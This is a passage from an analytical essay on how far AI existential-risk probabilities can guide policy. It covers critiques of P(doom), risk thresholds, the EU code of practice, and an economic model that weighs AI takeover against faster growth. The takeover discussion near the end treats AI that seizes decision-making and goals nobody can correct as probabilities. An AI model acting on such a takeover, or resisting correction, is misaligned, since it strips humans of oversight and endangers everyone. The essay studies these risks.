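The figure for the risk that AI adds can also be negative, because AI might help scientists spot new diseases sooner and develop vaccines faster. Some tournament teams argued that it could improve security as well as weaken it, and the critical review of *The Precipice* points out that far more people work on preventing disease than on causing it. That advantage may not be enough, since a single successful attack could kill millions before defenders catch up.

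Forecasts may already include some of this benefit. The tournament teams most commonly read history as showing a yearly chance of about 0.3% to 0.35% that natural diseases kill more than 1% of humanity within five years, which implies a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The superforecasters gave 4% and the experts 8%, largely because they expected medicine to keep improving. If they expected AI to contribute to that improvement, an analyst who lowers their figures again to allow for AI will count the benefit twice.

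The 2026 panel's medians give little sign that experts expect AI to make the world much safer overall. If other causes of catastrophe are independent of AI, the medians for rapid progress, 10% for AI and 15% for all causes, imply a 5.6% chance of catastrophe from those other causes. With slow progress, AI's 2% and its share of about 30% of the total risk imply roughly 4.8%. These figures are rough because they are derived from medians, but they don't suggest that faster AI progress reduces the other risks.

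The size of the other risks also limits how much AI could help by reducing them. Suppose they would total 5.6% this century without advanced AI. If AI eliminated them all but brought a 10% risk of its own, humanity would still be in more danger. If the other risks were 4.8% and AI brought a 2% risk, AI would have to cut the other risks by about two fifths to offset its own.

Over a longer period the answer may change, because AI might permanently end dangers that would otherwise return every century. Ord's figures imply an 8.7% chance of existential catastrophe from everything except AI in the next hundred years, and about 17% over two hundred if the rate stayed the same. Accepting a single 10% risk from AI to remove those dangers for good would lower the total risk over two hundred years. This supports building such an AI at some point, but doesn't show that people should build it quickly.

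The risk added by delaying AI depends on the yearly risk from everything else. A 5.6% chance over the 74 years to 2100 is about 0.08% a year. If AI would remove all of that risk on arrival, delaying it for a year would add about 0.08 percentage points. The delay would still lower the total risk if it reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, for example from 10% to 9.9%. This calculation leaves out people who would die during the delay from diseases that AI might have cured.

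## Deciding how far to rely on the numbers

The case for delaying AI by a year depended on whether the delay would cut the risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. Informed people's estimates of the total risk differ by tens of percentage points, so no government could use them today to decide whether to delay AI. Some critics argue that governments should ignore these probabilities altogether.

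### No past cases, no theory and no track record

Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most careful version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the liberal democratic principle that a state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They argue that a government that bans companies from releasing AI models openly owes them an explanation, and that a forecaster's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe isn't an adequate one. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or to private companies using them.

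A forecaster might justify a probability by counting similar cases. Car insurers do this, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as the similar cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these contains any information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

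A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small ones, and data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of rough estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain. Even if these are right, they don't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

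That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record doesn't show we can trust their judgement about AI extinction, because it is as unlike the questions forecasters normally answer as alien landings are unlike elections. They add that it is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether someone exaggerates small risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%, which exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to answer about a hundred million questions before the more accurate one had a 95% chance of scoring higher on a standard logarithmic measure.

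That figure overstates the problem, because most of the noise comes from giving the two forecasters different questions. If they answer the same ones, about 110,000 questions are enough. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 are enough. So we can test people on rare events, though not on events like AI extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. They give two plausible reasons, which are self-selection among AI researchers and the existence of circles where a high P(doom) signals commitment to the cause. Their third reason is weaker. They think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of her range because logarithmic scoring gives an infinite penalty for putting a probability of zero on something that then happens. But her best answer under that rule is the mean of her range, as they acknowledge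 in a footnote, and a decision-maker needs the mean.

### The critics of autumn 2026

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" drew new criticism in September 2026, much of it about how the public would interpret it. Gold points out that most people will take a percentage from Anthropic's head of alignment science for an expert estimate, like an epidemiologist's forecast during Covid. But epidemiologists had earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology to work from. He wants AI researchers to explain how things could go wrong without giving numbers.

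In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the journalist Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that people trust it because of the speaker's reputation. She doesn't think averaging many hunches helps. She is right that an average keeps any error that everyone shares, but it reduces the errors that people make independently, and taking the median improved accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions. She also worries that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database. That may be true, but it doesn't affect how accurate the estimates are.

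In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) asks what the forecasts are for. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their figures might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew P(doom) was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for engineered pathogens, escaped AI systems or a gradual loss of control. This is a strong objection to exchanging single numbers, but a much weaker one to step-by-step estimates, because an analyst can't put a probability on each step without describing what happens in it.

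Harford sees some advantage in a new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast AI disasters of many sizes, from killing a thousand people to killing a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller disasters, which might provide evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that anyone can extrapolate to larger disasters from the deaths AI has caused so far. There are too few to show a trend, and they come from today's technology, while people mostly fear later technology.

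### A decision implies a number

Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a programme that would remove one hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI, whatever that risk is. With eight billion people alive, the benefits are:

| Risk of extinction from AI | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | 304,000 | $33,000 |
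| 0.0125% | 10,000 | $1 million |

If the government would normally pay $1 million to save a life but turns this programme down, it is acting as if the risk were below 0.0125%, or as if the programme would work less well than assumed. Officials may never mention a probability, but their choice makes sense only for some probabilities. Leaving the number out also makes their assumption harder to challenge.

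The programme is worth funding whether the probability of catastrophe is 1% or 10%, so this decision doesn't require a precise estimate. The estimate of what the programme would achieve matters just as much. If it removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the break-even probability would rise to 1.25%, so the government should fund it at 10% but not at 1%. If it were as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount, no probability of catastrophe could justify it.

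Narayanan and Kapoor worry about this kind of arithmetic, because with billions of lives at stake even a doubtful 1% seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They want governments to choose policies that suit a wide range of estimates and are worth having even if the risk is negligible. Checks on orders for synthetic DNA are a good example, since they also hinder attackers who don't use AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader of their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk, and suggested that policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high. I think the reader is right, because exposing people to a danger they haven't accepted needs a justification, just as restricting them does.

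Another reader pointed out that AI risk has no clear baseline for what happens if people do nothing, whereas an estimate of asteroid risk can simply leave out any attempt to deflect the asteroid. People create the danger from AI themselves, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here. A milder conclusion is that forecasters should compare two specific policies rather than imagine a world with no safety work.

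Replacing numbers with words doesn't remove the disagreement either. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor use this story to show that people interpret the same number very differently. They remark that 15% is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%. The number was also useful, because without it nobody would have noticed how unusual her optimism was.

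Forecasters can also score many of the steps in a decomposition, though not the whole. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI milestones, especially effects on jobs or military spending, which they find more informative than exam results. Scoring has already shown that both groups in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress. But the later steps, where forecasters disagree most, may stay untested until it is too late. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* compares people's worldviews to programming languages. An outcome that is simple to express in one may be very complicated in another, so two ideal reasoners could start from different probabilities. The essay argues that the data people are gathering now can't show which worldview is better. The eight-week study of sceptics and concerned researchers partly supports this, since answering even its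 best questions would be expected to remove little of the disagreement.

### How much evidence there is for a number

Two people can both put the risk at 25%, one after years of relevant experiments and the other almost entirely by guessing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to tell these estimates apart. Suppose you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

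Lohn proposes that experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to 100%: evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. An expert with 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance arrives at a probability of 25%. So does one with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, because 0.1 is a quarter of 0.4. But the first expert thinks catastrophe is mostly implausible, while the second can rule out almost nothing. Lohn suggests that policymakers who hear a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

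If both experts had to bet today, they would accept the same odds. But a little new evidence could move the second expert's estimate a long way, so it makes sense for her to pay for research and avoid irreversible choices. The division into three parts is still a judgement, so it won't satisfy anyone who rejects the 25% as a guess.

### Risk thresholds

A company deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how much risk that model would add, which P(doom) doesn't measure. In other industries, regulators set a risk threshold, a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. US aviation rules allow failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely at most once per billion flight hours. British regulators consider a nuclear plant unacceptable if its chance of killing a given member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 per year, and broadly acceptable if that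 chance is below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly chance of dying in it equals the yearly chance that it happens. The tournament's superforecasters gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.38% chance, or about 1 in 20,000 a year, which falls in the middle range of the nuclear standard. The AI experts' 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, well into the unacceptable range. A planner using this standard would therefore have to decide which group to believe. She might also want a stricter limit for an accident that kills everyone at once.

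Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare risk thresholds with two limits that are easier to check. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training. It is easy to measure early but only loosely related to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. A capability threshold, which AI companies already use, is something a model can do that makes extra safeguards necessary. They recommend setting a risk threshold first, using a risk model to work out which capabilities would exceed it, and then relying mainly on tests for those capabilities.

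The 2025 forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics show how this could work. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths. Experts estimated that AI able to help half of non-experts make live influenza virus would add 0.95 points, or 0.1 with safeguards. The regulator would then make that ability the capability threshold and require any company whose model reaches it to have the safeguards in place. But one of the safeguards is a law on DNA sales, which only a government can pass.

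A risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Partly for that reason, and because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. In 2024 they found that AI companies didn't appear to have clear limits on the risk they would accept.

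### What the EU code asks of AI companies

Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" from them. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice or in some other way, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

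The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits companies that sign the code to write scenarios for each systemic risk, model the risk with at least state-of-the-art methods, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros, or a word such as "moderate" or "critical". For the main risks, companies then define tiers of danger based on what the model can do and, if they wish, on risk estimates. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable with a safety margin, which has to allow for errors in the assessment and take into account how accurate similar assessments have been.

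A company can therefore follow the code without calculating a probability of catastrophe. That is reasonable while the numbers are so uncertain, but a word like "moderate" hides disagreement, as "techno-optimist" did. Each company also decides which risks are acceptable, but must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set such limits.

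### How much risk is faster growth worth?

The decision whether to build very powerful AI at all does depend on the total risk. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much of it a planner acting for all of humanity should accept in return for faster growth. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and use four probabilities, each conditional on the events before it:

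- p₁: such AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p₂: it takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere.
- p₃: its goals conflict with human welfare from the start.
- p₄: its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when they later turn out to be harmful.

There are two routes to doom, which exclude each other, so

P(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1−p₃)p₄.

If all four values are 50%, this gives 12.5% + 6.25% ≈ 19%. Growiec and Prettner also choose values that roughly reproduce the estimates of well-known people and groups, and warn that the values are only illustrations. The table shows some of these scenarios. Its last column, calculated from the same four values, gives the chance of a takeover that goes well.

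| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | P(doom) | Good takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 95% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 73% | 3% |
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 1.6% |

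The middle three have a similar P(doom), but their chances of a good takeover range from 6% to 65%. This matters because, in the model, only a takeover brings explosive growth, on the theory that human decision-makers would hold the economy back. If AI could greatly speed up growth with people still in charge, the planner would have less reason to gamble.

In the main comparison, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without a takeover and by 30% a year after a good one. A takeover is bad with probability p, and a bad one kills everyone immediately. If V₀ is the value of the future without a takeover and V₁ its value after a good one, the planner should accept a takeover only if (1−p)V₁ is greater than V₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − V₀/V₁.

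The acceptable risk depends heavily on how much people gain from getting richer. Growiec and Prettner prefer to assume that the benefit of extra consumption has an upper limit. V₀ is then 99.72% of V₁, so the planner should accept a risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage in the paper mistakenly gives 0.0028%.) If the benefit grows without limit, with the logarithm of consumption, V₀ is only 55% of V₁ and the planner should accept a risk of up to 45%.

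The gamble is worth 99% of V₁ if the risk is 1%, and 90% if it is 10%. Both values are below 99.72%, so the planner refuses at either risk under the preferred assumption, but both are above 55%, so she accepts at either risk under the logarithmic one. Growiec and Prettner make this comparison for 75 combinations of growth rate, patience and attitude to risk, and raising the risk from 1% to 10% changes the decision in only two of them.

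These limits apply to the chance of doom *given a takeover*, so we can't compare them directly with P(doom). In the "Nothing Ever Changes" scenario, for example, the chance of doom given a takeover is 19%, but P(doom) is 0.38%.

The 0.28% also depends on an easily missed input, which implies that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. If that minimum is a dollar a day, the average person would consume $17 million of goods and services a year. Someone that rich has almost nothing to gain from growth if its benefits have an upper limit, which is why the planner accepts so little risk. With a more realistic multiple of 100, or $36,500 a year, the same formula gives a risk limit of 6.2%, so the planner should accept a 1% risk and refuse a 10% one. With a multiple of 20, the risk limit is 14%, and she should accept both.

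The model's results about spending are less sensitive to this input. With logarithmic benefits, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, and 19% to remove a 1% risk. With a multiple of 100 instead of 47,000, the figures are still 77% and 14%. The world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, which Growiec and Prettner consider far too little. But their percentages are for removing the risk completely, and the model doesn't estimate how much any real budget would reduce it.
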